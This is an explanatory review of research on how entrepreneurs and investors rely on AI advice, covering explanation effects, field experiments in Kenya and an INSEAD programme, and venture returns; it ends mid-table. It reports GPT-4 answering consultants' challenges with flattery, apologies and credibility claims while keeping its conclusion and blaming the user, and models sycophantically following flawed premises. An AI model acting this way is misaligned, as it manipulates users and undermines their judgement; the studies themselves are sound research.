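Weight of advice measures how far people shift their estimates toward the advice, but not whether they should have. For yes-or-no choices, a table of four outcomes separates the two kinds of mistake, following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice. Suppose an investor judges 100 start-ups, then sees an AI's verdicts, which differ from hers on 40. The AI is right on 26 of those 40.

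| | She follows the AI | She keeps her own answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (26) | 13: good advice used | 13: under-reliance |
| AI wrong (14) | 7: over-reliance | 7: bad advice avoided |

In a hypothetical case, an investor makes 40 yes-or-no decisions with advice from an AI that is right on 26 of them. She follows half of the good advice and half of the bad, so she gets 20 decisions right, fewer than the 26 she would have got by always following the AI. A second investor also follows the advice 20 times, but the AI is right on 19 of those occasions, so she gets 32 right. A study that recorded only how often people took the advice would find no difference between them.

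Many published findings measure how often people follow AI advice, which is easier to measure than whether they were right to follow it. These findings need careful reading, because a change that makes people follow more advice will usually make them follow more of both the good and the bad advice.

### Written reasons

LLMs can justify almost any recommendation in fluent prose. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, tested how those justifications affect people who screen early-stage ventures. They worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for start-ups with a social purpose, and randomly drew 48 of the 531 entries to its 2024 health challenge. Of the 228 screeners, 72 were MIT Solve staff, judges or affiliates, and most of the rest were business undergraduates.

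Screeners passed or rejected each entry on five criteria. Three were factual, such as whether the product had reached the prototype stage. The other two were judgements, such as whether the entry was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, in random order: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation, or with the recommendation and GPT-4's reasons for it. They had two and a half minutes per entry, timed by a countdown.

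The table shows how often screeners passed an entry, depending on what GPT-4 recommended.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Reject on a matter of judgement | 76% | 56% | 45% |

Reasons made no clear difference in the first two rows. In the last row, they lowered the pass rate by a further 11.5 points and affected experts about as much as novices. Written reasons had the most influence when they explained why an entry wasn't good enough, which people couldn't check for themselves the way they could check whether it had a prototype.

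Screeners without AI agreed with GPT-4 on 54% of decisions. That is barely better than the 47% expected by chance, given that the screeners passed 68% of entries and GPT-4 passed 42%. Agreement rose to 73% when screeners saw GPT-4's recommendation and to 75% when they also saw its reasons.

More agreement with GPT-4 is an improvement only if GPT-4 was right. Lane and her co-authors compared the decisions with those of independent experts, but the results they report have changed. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that both AI groups did better than people without AI. According to the abstract for a November 2026 seminar at TECHNIS, a research group on innovation, only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. Adding reasons did not improve decision quality in any version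 of the results.

In the newer analysis, the failure lies in rejections. Wright (2026) explains in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that screeners who read GPT-4's reasons turned down more entries that the expert panel would have advanced. They also made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person spots a bad recommendation and rejects it. For an investor, turning down a good company is the worse mistake, because a second screen can catch a weak company that passes the first, but nobody reviews the rejections. The analysis still judges decisions against expert opinion, not later success.

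### When an explanation helps

Other experiments suggest that explanations help when the reader can easily check them. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which people solved problems with help from an AI that was often wrong. One experiment used visual puzzles, where the solver picks the shape that completes a pattern, and another used logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw a written explanation from an LLM, and others saw only the AI's estimate of how likely its answer was to be right.

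| What people saw with the AI's answer | AI errors they corrected: puzzles | AI errors they corrected: logic |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation written by an LLM | 16.2% | 47.5% |
| Probability that the answer was right | 37.5% | 35.0% |

On the logic questions, people who read LLM explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 55.5% for people who read expert-written explanations and 60% for the AI alone. If the LLM claimed that an argument confused correlation with cause, readers could check the claim against the argument. To check a verbal explanation of a visual pattern, they had to translate it back into shapes, and most people probably didn't bother.

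The puzzle result is less certain than the numbers suggest. Each condition had 20 people, and the differences in error correction just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The explanations also had an advantage that a focus on errors hides. People who read them accepted 84.2% of the AI's correct answers, compared with 75.8% for those who saw probabilities. If a is the share of answers that the AI gets right, explanations lead to more correct decisions when

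0.842a + 0.162(1 − a) > 0.758a + 0.375(1 − a)

which is true when a is above about 0.72. With a very accurate AI, even an explanation that lulls people into agreement may do more good than harm.

Helena Vasconcelos, whose experiments had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI, argues in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* that people weigh the effort involved and engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task. An LLM's 300-word case for rejecting a start-up is rarely simpler than deciding whether to reject it, but a sentence pointing to the page where the sales forecast assumes 40% growth may be.

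### Challenging a model, and being agreed with

An investor who doubts a recommendation can question the model about it. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied what happened when Boston Consulting Group consultants did this with GPT-4, as Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*. The consultants worked on a brand case like the one in the firm's earlier experiment, and the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 of them. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244. The 72 were probably only those who tried to check GPT-4's answers.

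When consultants asked GPT-4 to justify its conclusion, it typically produced more supporting statistics. When they pressed further, the replies added apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further questions drew a wider mix of arguments, including claims of credibility and references to what "we" had found. One reply included an apology for the confusion, but attributed that confusion to the consultant's failure to supply financial data.

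These logs are good evidence of how GPT-4 responded to challenges, but weaker evidence that its arguments changed decisions, because no comparison group checked the same answers in another way. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one may change its answer more readily when challenged. That would not necessarily be better, because a model that accepts every objection is no more help in judging whether an objection is right than a model that accepts none.

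Researchers call the tendency to go along with the user sycophancy. Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested four models for it, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1, on 30 management scenarios from day-to-day operations to strategy. Given instructions that rested on a flawed assumption, some models challenged it, while others tended to comply. A founder might write, "Hospitals buy as quickly as restaurants, so plan our first year on that basis." A sycophantic model would return a detailed twelve-month plan, and the detail would make her mistake harder to see.

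In the same study, people first cleared up vague points in the scenario, such as an undefined goal or a missing deadline. This improved the models' advice at all three levels, especially how well it kept to the constraints of the case. The researchers scored the written advice with an automated judge validated against people. They didn't test whether the advice improved managers' decisions.

GPT-4 kept to its own earlier position in one study, and the newer models adopted the user's position in the other. Both results may have the same cause, a tendency to continue from a position already in the conversation. This is a conjecture, since the two studies used different models and tasks. But it gives an investor a reason to keep her opinion out of the prompt, and to check an answer she doubts in a new conversation or against the original documents.

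### Less effort, more confidence

Some people follow AI advice because they have stopped working on the problem themselves. Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing mental work to a tool, which is harmless when the tool is reliable and the skill unimportant, as with a calculator. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School use the stronger term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In their 2026 experiments on reasoning puzzles, they secretly controlled whether a chatbot was right. Compared with people who had no chatbot, its users did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Using it raised their confidence even when it was wrong.

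Cohen and her colleagues found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. According to SmarterArticles, 27 people answered each visual puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence hardly changed. Their confidence went up after they saw the explanation, although their accuracy was then 48.8%.

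Better AI can lead people to put even less effort into their decisions. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI recommendations of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and judged them less accurately than recruiters with the weaker AI. They had less reason to look closely, so they missed more of the AI's mistakes.

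Paying people to stay alert becomes expensive because AI failures are rare and unpredictable, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Suppose an analyst takes half an hour to check each recommendation. If the AI is wrong one time in five, she finds an error every two and a half hours on average. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, each error takes 50 hours to find, and nearly all her checks confirm the AI's recommendation. A bonus for each error she catches would have to be 20 times as large to pay her the same for her time.

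Founders face a similar trade-off, but have no employer to set their incentives. The review by Lu and colleagues lists it among the trade-offs of generative AI. Entrepreneurs may feel more capable but also become overconfident, and they may get more done while thinking, learning and remembering less. Much of the underlying research comes from related fields such as education and office work, so the size of the effect on founders is unclear.

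### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore advice that would have helped them. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this algorithm aversion in 2015. In some of their experiments, participants predicted how well MBA students would perform and could bet on either their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less willing to bet on it, even if they had seen it outperform a person.

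Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite and called it algorithm appreciation. Participants gave the same numerical advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Experienced forecasters, however, discounted the algorithm's advice and became less accurate as a result.

The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail and Logg's hadn't. An investor may therefore trust a new model too much at first, then drop it after one embarrassing miss without counting how often it was right. This is likely in venture investing, because most start-ups fail and even an excellent forecaster will back many that do.

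People can rely too little on AI advice even when they see how confident the AI is. In an experiment discussed by MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than the AI alone. They could have matched it by copying its answer, so they must have given its confidence too little weight.

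Some people reject AI advice because they worry about how accepting it would look. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. Workers knew that an evaluator's feedback would influence whether they got more work. They followed the AI less when the evaluator could see how much they relied on it, and their performance fell. Sorting images is very different from choosing companies, but a junior partner whose investment committee values judgement has the same motive to disagree with the software sometimes.

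Whether decision-makers follow AI advice depends on their authority to override it as well as their attitude towards it. In a 2024 study, Hyunjin Kim and colleagues followed an inspections department's pilot of two algorithms, one simple and one more sophisticated, for deciding where to send inspectors. Both predicted violations substantially better than the department's usual practice, yet its decisions didn't improve. Inspectors were free to override the rankings and often did, partly to serve other aims of the organisation, and their overrides didn't produce better results. A fund that buys a good forecasting model but lets partners disregard it may also see no benefit. Taking that freedom away would be a mistake if partners have relevant information that the model lacks. The fund can find out whether they do by keeping a log of their overrides.

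### What the remedies gained and cost

The best-supported remedy for over-reliance is to record one's own judgement before seeing the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's answer, such as having them decide first or making them wait for the answer. These reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But participants rated the most effective designs lowest, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. In interviews, several of the MIT Solve screeners asked for such a step, but Lane and colleagues warn that it would add time and effort to every evaluation.

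Starting to develop an idea before turning to AI may also make people feel more ownership of the result, as it did for employees in an experiment at the clothing company H&M (Nordqvist, 2026, *Starting an idea without AI changed employees' sense of ownership*). That might offset the loss of ownership that Kanis and colleagues found among chatbot users. The H&M researchers measured whether employees said they would promote their ideas, not whether the ideas made money. Attachment to a first idea could also make people slower to accept good advice. However, Cohen's puzzle-solvers, who answered alone first, still became 12.8 points more accurate after seeing the AI's answer.

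Asking for the case against has a weaker record. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested a system that offered evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation. Decisions didn't improve significantly, and people made little use of the evidence. In the start-up experiment, longer lists of pros and cons also made chatbot users feel overloaded. Walsh suggests having a second LLM criticise the first one's output. This saves the person effort, but both models may make the same error, and Walsh reports no test of whether it improves decisions.

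Withholding explanations helped the MIT Solve screeners, but on the logic questions, people who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, 24 percentage points fewer than those who could read its reasoning. Withholding explanations can also keep decision-makers from learning that an AI is biased. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants decided on real $10,000 loans using an AI's predictions of who would default. They were more likely to override the AI when an explanation revealed that it had penalised women or non-white applicants. When their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

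A second experiment in that study found that people undervalued explanations even when the explanations complemented their private information and would have made their decisions more accurate. For example, an investor may have heard from a customer that a large contract is about to end. Without an explanation, she can't tell whether the AI's advice already accounts for the loss.

One way to keep most of these gains is to reveal the information in stages. The investor first writes down her verdict and her main reason, outside the chat so that the model can't echo them. She then sees the AI's recommendation without its explanation. She opens the explanation only if the recommendation differs from her verdict, and she reads it for facts that she can check in the application. Nobody has tested this full sequence on investment decisions. It would add perhaps a minute to each application on which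 she and the AI agree, and leave most of her time for the applications on which they disagree.

The remedy an investor needs depends on her own reliance table. The first investor in the earlier example got 13 decisions wrong by rejecting good advice and 7 by accepting bad advice. A warning about persuasive chatbots would probably make her reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. Because the AI was right in 26 of their 40 disagreements, she would then make fewer correct decisions.

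## What happens to the business: field experiments with entrepreneurs

In most of the experiments so far, people judged cases that researchers had chosen, and no company suffered if they followed bad advice. Two field experiments tracked real businesses instead. One gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser and recorded their revenue and profit. The other gave start-ups around the world the same AI tools, but showed only half of them how other companies had reorganised their work around AI.

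### An AI adviser for Kenyan business owners

Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran the Kenyan experiment in 2023 and published it in Management Science as *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They recruited 640 owners through online adverts that didn't mention AI. The businesses included food stalls, clothes shops, poultry farms and cyber cafés, and earned an average of 19,550 shillings (about $120) a month.

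The researchers gave 322 randomly selected owners free use of a WhatsApp adviser built on GPT-4. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and owners could type a number for more detail on one. The researchers instructed it to avoid costly solutions. They also warned owners that its advice might be wrong and urged them to think carefully about what to adopt.

The other 318 owners got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. Earlier research had found that simply sending people such material has no effect on their business, so the guides were a placebo. Giving both groups some help made it less likely that owners with AI would report better results just because researchers had paid them attention.

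Owners reported their weekly and monthly revenue and profit in three surveys before the adviser became available and four afterwards, over about two months. The researchers combined these revenue and profit figures into one performance index and compared owners who started above the median with those who started below it.

| Owners | Effect of access to the AI adviser | p-value | p-value after correction for several tests |
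|---|---|---|---|
| All | None detected | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Below the median at the start | Nearly 10% worse | Below 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Above the median at the start | Over 15% better | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Gap between the two groups | Over 0.20 SD | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The average effect could still be large enough to matter to most owners. The team's 2024 working paper estimated it at 0.05 SD, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16. An average gain of 0.40 SD, the largest that earlier experiments on office tasks had found, is therefore very unlikely. But for monthly profit, a gain of 0.16 SD would be about 4,500 shillings, or 17% of what owners without AI earned.

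Many accounts of the study give the gap between strong and weak starters as 0.27 SD, which is the 2024 figure. The gap was nearly 0.25 in a later preprint and over 0.20 in the published version. The estimated gain for strong starters has also shrunk, from just over 20% in the first version. Accounts differ on the number of owners too. HBS AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most* mentions "over 300 entrepreneurs", which is roughly the number who had the adviser.

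### Questions, advice and choices

An owner's results might depend on what she asked, what the AI suggested or which suggestions she carried out. The researchers had every message and had also asked owners in both groups to describe recent changes to their businesses. They could therefore compare, at each stage, owners who had started out strong with those who had started out weak.

| | Weak starters | Strong starters |
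|---|---|---|
| Messages sent (median) | 9 | 8 |
| Words per question | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| Suggestions received (median) | 15 | 15 |
| Words per answer | 168 | 166 |

The two groups also asked about similar topics. In the 2024 working paper, the researchers trained a program to predict from an owner's messages whether she had started strong or weak. It was right 49.2% of the time, while always guessing the larger group would have been right 51.8% of the time. The program did no better with the AI's answers. The two groups' conversations didn't differ in any obvious way, though the program could have missed a subtle difference, such as whether a question identified the real problem.

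The next step was to check whether owners followed the advice. A match between the advice and an owner's changes proves little, because a poultry farmer will write about chickens both in her questions and in her description of what she changed. But the AI knew only what owners had told it in their messages, so if two owners ask about the same thing and only one answer includes the word "delivery", that difference can't come from anything else about their businesses. With the wording of the questions held constant, a word was 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear in an owner's account of her changes if the AI had used it in its answers. This increase was slightly larger for strong starters than for weak ones, so strong starters didn't succeed by ignoring the AI.

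The remaining explanation is that owners chose different advice to carry out. Strong starters with the adviser used about 20% more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", than strong starters without it, which suggests that their changes were more specific. One owner described "renting out gaming accessories in my cyber cafe following advice from your AI". Another found a way to get power during blackouts. Weak starters more often reported advertising or cutting prices.

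| Owners who reported discounts or advertising | With guides | With the AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Weak starters | 41% | 53% |
| Strong starters | 55% | 50% |

Otis and colleagues conclude that weak starters picked generic suggestions that didn't suit their businesses. Discounts and advertising can't be harmful in general, though, because strong starters without AI reported them about as often as weak starters with AI. They may have hurt weak starters because they were wrong for those businesses, but word counts aren't enough to establish that.

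There are other reasons to treat this explanation as provisional. The researchers had planned to find the cause with survey questions on subjects such as management practices and innovation, and turned to the messages only after those questions showed no consistent pattern. In their February 2024 draft, they had also given a different explanation, later dropped, that weak starters asked for help with harder problems.

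### A milk seller and a fast-food owner

The researchers published two full conversations, one from each group. The entrepreneur from the weaker-starting group sold milk and was losing customers after passing on a supplier's price increase. The AI made five suggestions, and the seller typed "5" to hear more about flexible pricing. Its ideas included giving a free litre with every ten and occasionally running buy-one-get-one-free offers.

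A discount is risky for a business with a thin margin. If m is the profit margin and d the discount, both as shares of the original price, then sales must grow by this much to keep profit the same:

d/(m − d)

Suppose the seller buys milk at 50 shillings a litre and sells it at 60. A 10% discount cuts the profit on each litre from 10 shillings to 4, so the seller would have to sell 150% more milk to earn the same profit. Buy-one-get-one-free would bring in 60 shillings for two litres that cost 100. The AI did not ask about the seller's costs before suggesting these offers. The conversation doesn't show whether the seller tried them.

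The seller then asked what else to stock and chose other dairy products from the AI's list. The AI advised asking customers what they wanted, finding suppliers and testing a small quantity first. The seller asked for more detail only about suppliers. In later messages, the seller reported that no supplier was reliable, that customers didn't like the new products and that yoghurt had failed. The AI suggested cheese, home delivery and desserts, among other ideas. The seller picked desserts and this time asked how to research the market.

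The strong starter ran a fast-food stall beside a minibus terminus, surrounded by competitors. The AI recommended a distinctive menu, a loyalty scheme and community events. The owner objected that community events were expensive and that unusual dishes would cost more to make, which could drive away low-income customers. The AI then suggested cheaper versions, such as paper punch cards and dishes made from affordable local ingredients.

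The owner later tried one new special meal, reported fair returns and asked whether to replace the whole menu at higher prices. The AI advised adding dishes one at a time and asking customers what they thought. The owner replied that many customers were passengers on their way elsewhere, so their opinions might be unreliable. The AI then suggested asking regulars and noting which dishes customers left unfinished.

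Six of the milk seller's ten messages were just numbers picked from the AI's list of options, compared with two of the fast-food owner's fourteen. These two conversations exaggerate the difference between weak and strong starters. Across the whole sample, weak starters sent an average of 5.4 such messages and strong starters 4.6. Neither conversation includes the owner's later profits.

The fast-food owner's approach still makes sense for anyone using an AI adviser. The owner gave the adviser details about costs and customers that it couldn't have had otherwise. The owner also tried one dish before considering a new menu, so the loss would have been small if the dish had failed.

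### How far to trust the split

Researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will eventually find a group that seems to gain or lose. To guard against this, Otis and colleagues registered three ways to divide the sample before the first survey after the launch: by earlier performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT. They also corrected for multiple tests by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplying each by the number of tests divided by its rank.

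| Split | p-value | Calculation | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier performance | 0.01 | 0.01 × 3/1 | 0.03 |
| Gender | 0.24 | 0.24 × 3/2 | 0.36 |
| Previous use of ChatGPT | 0.52 | 0.52 × 3/3 | 0.52 |

The researchers also tested the gap between the groups directly. This is better than comparing which group's result was significant, because one can be significant and the other not even when the effects are nearly the same. The evidence supports both the loss among weak starters and the gap between the groups, but the gain among strong starters is less certain.

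Owners reported all these figures themselves, and one who liked the adviser may have remembered her profits as higher than they were. Strong starters with AI were about ten percentage points more likely than those without it to mention AI unprompted when describing changes, so enthusiasm may have inflated their reported gain, but it can't easily explain why weak starters reported losses.

The short follow-up could make the losses look worse than they were. An owner pays for advertising immediately, but new customers may take months to become regulars, so two months of data could include most of the cost and little of the benefit.

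The experiment also can't prove that owners who started with higher profits had better judgement, because the researchers randomised who got the AI adviser, not how profitable each business was at the start. Owners who earn more may also have more cash to try an idea properly, better locations or customers who can afford something new. A founder therefore can't tell from her profits alone whether AI will harm her business or whether she is good at choosing advice.

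A newer model than GPT-4 might ask about the milk seller's margin before suggesting a discount, and if its suggestions are better, owners who choose carelessly among them will do less damage to their businesses. But few of these owners' competitors had a similar adviser in 2023. Otis and colleagues warn that if most businesses used one, they could become more alike, which could lower everyone's profits.

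### Showing start-ups where to use AI

Two years later, Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, who also worked on the Kenyan study, ran an experiment in which every company had AI. Their *Mapping AI into Production* (2026) followed 515 start-ups in an online programme run by the business school INSEAD. Just over half had already launched a product, and the median team had four people.

Every start-up received about $25,000 worth of AI credits and software, along with three hours of technical training a week. The only planned difference was in the business teaching, mainly a weekly one-hour workshop. For 260 start-ups, it covered standard topics such as identifying customers and testing ideas. The other 255 studied companies that had reorganised around AI. Nielsen, in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, describes four of them:

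| Company | What it changed |
|---|---|
| Gamma, presentation software | One product manager used AI to release features that had needed a whole team |
| Ryz Labs, prototyping | It built three versions of a product at once and revised the best one during a call with a user |
| FazeShift, invoicing | AI handled a whole eight-step process, leaving people to deal with exceptions |
| Ranger, software testing | It sold testing as a manual service first, then automated the routine steps |

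The researchers call the difficulty these lessons addressed the "mapping problem", which means discovering where and how AI creates value in a firm's production process. People tend to use a new tool on the task in front of them, such as drafting emails. Speeding up one task may hardly affect the business. If a task takes a share f of the total time and AI makes it s times faster, the whole process takes this fraction of its original time:

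1 − f + f/s

In Nielsen's example, doubling the speed of one of ten equally long steps saves only 5% of the total time. Even if that step took no time, the saving would be 10%.

The refrigerator-sensor founder might need 20 months to get from a first meeting with a hospital to its first payment, 18 of them spent waiting for approval. Using AI to do all the other work twice as fast would save one month. If AI helped her prepare safety documents that shortened approval by a fifth, she would save more than three and a half months. She would have to list the steps and how long each one takes to see which use saves more time.

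The start-ups that studied the AI examples did better on most measures:

| Outcome | Start-ups shown AI examples, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 8.8 compared with 6.1, or 44% more |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Likelihood of gaining paying customers | 18% higher, or 11 percentage points |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as much |
| Outside investment sought | 39.5% less, or about $220,000 |
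| Demand for labour | No change |

The extra tasks were mostly internal, such as building products and financial models. Start-ups in the two groups did about the same amount of outside work, such as talking to customers and pitching to investors.

Every company in this experiment already had AI tools, so the results measure the value of knowing where to use them, not what a founder would gain by buying them. Some of the lessons would also be useful without AI. For example, selling a service by hand before automating it, as Ranger did, is a cheap way to learn what customers need. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing good business examples of any kind.

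### What the revenue figure measures

Founders reported their own revenue in weekly surveys, and many had none. Thinking Aides' *The Mapping Problem*, a close reading of the paper, points to a chart in which 48.1% of the comparison group and 46.6% of the group shown AI examples had any revenue. If those figures are right, the lessons didn't help more start-ups begin earning, and the difference in revenue between the groups came from how much the earners made. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that more start-ups in the AI group gained paying customers, though some customers may have signed up without yet paying.

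The largest revenue gains were at the 90th percentile and above. An invented example shows how this can produce a large average gain while a typical company gains nothing:

| Revenue of ten start-ups | Comparison group | Group shown AI examples |
|---|---|---|
| Five start-ups | $0 each | $0 each |
| Four start-ups | $1,000 each | $1,000 each |
| One start-up | $16,000 | $34,000 |
| **Total** | **$20,000** | **$38,000** |

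The total is 1.9 times as high, but nine of the ten start-ups earn the same as their counterparts. In the real experiment, the top tenth of the group shown AI examples was about 25 companies, which is more than a single outlier but few enough that a different set of start-ups could produce quite a different ratio. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that one company in the programme went from no revenue to $40,000 in ten weeks. It had used AI to build a system for classification, compliance checks and bid pricing.

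Rare but very large successes may suit an investor who backs fifty companies. A founder has only one company, so the 11-point rise in the chance of gaining paying customers may matter more to her than the revenue ratio.

Buteau, in *ai adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, cites the researchers' estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. The start-ups shown AI examples found 2.7 more uses, and a 26% increase compounded 2.7 times multiplies revenue by about 1.9. So the estimate is the same revenue result divided among the extra uses, not separate evidence that each use raised revenue. It also assumes that the lessons raised revenue only by increasing the number of uses. If founders also learned to choose better uses, or to sell before they built, the 26% is too high.

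The registered plan for *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025) defines demand for capital as the amount of investment founders expected to seek, so the fall in demand does not show that they saved money. The published figures imply an average of about $560,000 in the comparison group and $340,000 in the other. Founders in the other group may have needed less. But one of their lessons was about Ranger, which had put off raising money, so some may have lowered their targets because the course had presented the delay as a good idea.

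The plan listed revenue and demand for capital as secondary outcomes. The three main outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of progress and whether the company was still operating six months after the programme. The paper appeared in March 2026, before the six-month check was due, and its results cover ten weeks.

An earlier experiment suggests why survival matters. In *Learning to Quit?*, Bailey, Fehder and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 553 science and technology start-ups short, intensive business training that did not focus on AI. Trained founders were more likely to close their companies, and did so sooner. Among companies that survived, those with trained founders were more likely to raise outside money. If measured over only ten weeks, the training might have seemed to have little effect. Closing a company can also be a good result if it saves the founder from spending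 two more years on an idea that won't work.

The ten-week experiment also didn't measure the quality of what the start-ups produced. Thinking Aides describes a company that used AI as a clinical affairs specialist to plan medical trials. A mistake in such a plan could far outweigh the time saved and might not become apparent until long after the programme ended.

### Comparing the two experiments

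| | Kenya | Start-up programme |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 640 small-business owners | 515 high-growth start-ups |
| What the researchers varied | Access to an AI adviser | Examples of how companies had reorganised around AI |
| What the comparison group had | Business guides | The same AI tools, with general business workshops |
| Follow-up | About two months | Ten weeks |
| Average result | No detectable effect on revenue and profit | 1.9 times the revenue |
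| Results by starting position | Strong starters did better than weak ones | No larger gains for companies that started ahead |

The two results may mean that access to AI does little until someone shows people how to use it, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this. The Kenyan owners had a 2023 chatbot that gave advice. The start-ups had tools from 2025 that could also write software and carry out tasks, and many of their founders were building software products. Testing the idea would require randomising both access to AI and examples of how to use it among the same businesses.

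The last row of the table can be consistent with the start-ups' revenue results. The biggest revenue gains were among the companies that ended the programme with the most revenue, which weren't necessarily the ones that had started with the most. In Kenya, by contrast, the researchers grouped owners by their earlier performance. An investor can identify the leading companies before giving them AI training, but can't know which will finish on top.

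The start-up experiment suggests that a fund that wants to help its companies should spend money on worked examples as well as software licences. A workshop is cheap to repeat, and the fund could offer it to a random half of its companies first. It should then compare the two groups' bank balances or invoices, which are less prone to memory errors than survey answers.

### Solo founders and smaller teams

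If AI can do work that once required a colleague, more people should be able to start a company alone. Kim, Kang and Song (2026), in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, studied 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new technology products and users vote for them. Launches rose from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. By 2025, launches by solo founders had grown 86% more than launches by teams. Solo founders' share rose most in fields that teams had dominated, such as business software and financial technology.

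Many of the new products were brief experiments that their makers didn't update in the year after launch. Meanwhile, teams took a growing share of the top places in the site's daily rankings. AI seems to have made it easier to launch a product alone, but not to build one that ranks among the best.

Part of the teams' growing lead may come from measuring success by a place in the daily top ten. The site had about 80 launches a day in 2022 and 113 in 2023, so the top ten shrank from 12% of launches to 9%. If teams were already more common among the very best products, their share of the top ten could rise even if their work didn't improve. The increase in solo launches would lower that share, so it's hard to know how large the effect is. Teams may also have more friends to vote for them, and a high place on launch day doesn't measure revenue.

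ChatGPT's release wasn't an experiment either. Technology companies laid off many workers around the same time, and some of them may have started projects alone for that reason. The timing and size of the change still make AI a plausible cause. A founder also can't conclude from these rankings that finding a partner would improve her product, because people with promising ideas may find it easier to attract one.

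Companies built around AI also tend to have smaller teams than other start-ups of the same age and industry, according to Kim and Koning's *AI-Native Firms* (2026). Their sample included nearly 2,900 companies from the accelerator Y Combinator and, as HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports, tens of thousands of other venture-backed companies.

| | AI-native firms, compared with similar start-ups |
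|---|---|
| Number of employees | 25% lower |
| Share of engineers | 13% higher |
| Share of entry-level workers | About 15% lower |
| Share of managers | About 15% lower |
| Valuation | About the same |

The same valuation divided among a quarter fewer people makes the value per employee a third higher. But a valuation is what investors think a company is worth, and they may have been paying extra for anything involving AI. The founders also chose to build around AI, so the comparison can't show that another company would become more valuable by cutting its staff. Kim and Koning attribute much of the pattern to AI inside the product. A company whose software answers customers' legal questions may need fewer lawyers, but a company that sells refrigerator sensors still needs someone to install them.

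Buteau, in *ai delegation is a management choice not a capability test*, describes a 2026 study of 199 start-up founders by Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning. The founders' decisions to delegate work to AI depended both on how capable they thought the AI was and on how willing they were to let go of the work. Better models alone may therefore not make all companies equally lean.

In a newer trial, *AI Agents and Entrepreneurial Performance*, Choi and Liu (2025) planned to give 75 founder teams full access to AI agents, which can carry out tasks by themselves, and another 75 only limited access. The teams would build software at a two-day event in September 2025. The registry entry lists no results yet. The planned measures are progress on the product, originality and the quality of the business strategy, scored partly by judges, so even a clear result would not show whether the agents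 helped anyone earn money.

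## How AI changes which companies investors back

Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies and hope to sell them years later for much more. Most stakes lose money, and a few earn nearly all the profit. An AI tool that makes a fund's typical investment safer can therefore lower its overall return if it leads the fund to turn down one of the few companies that would have earned most of the profit.

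### A few investments earn most of the money

*Venture Capital Performance over 30 years (US)* summarizes research by Gregory Brown and colleagues on 31,206 venture investments. About 60% of the investments lost money, and a fifth produced about 80% of the value. *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (Stanford, 2025) describes even more uneven returns, with around 80% of investments returning no more than the fund put in and fewer than 5% returning 20 times that amount.

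The best funds seem to have about the same share of failures as good ones, but larger successes. Chen reports in *Why startups are hard* that funds returning two to three times their money lose on about the same share of investments as funds returning more than five times. According to a16z's *Performance Data and the Babe Ruth Effect in Venture Capital*, investments that returned at least ten times the money averaged around 20 times in good funds and almost 70 times in great ones, though some of those great funds may just have been lucky once.

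Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 50 companies. It then adopts a tool that halves its failures but causes it to miss its one large success.

| Each company returns | Without the tool | With the tool |
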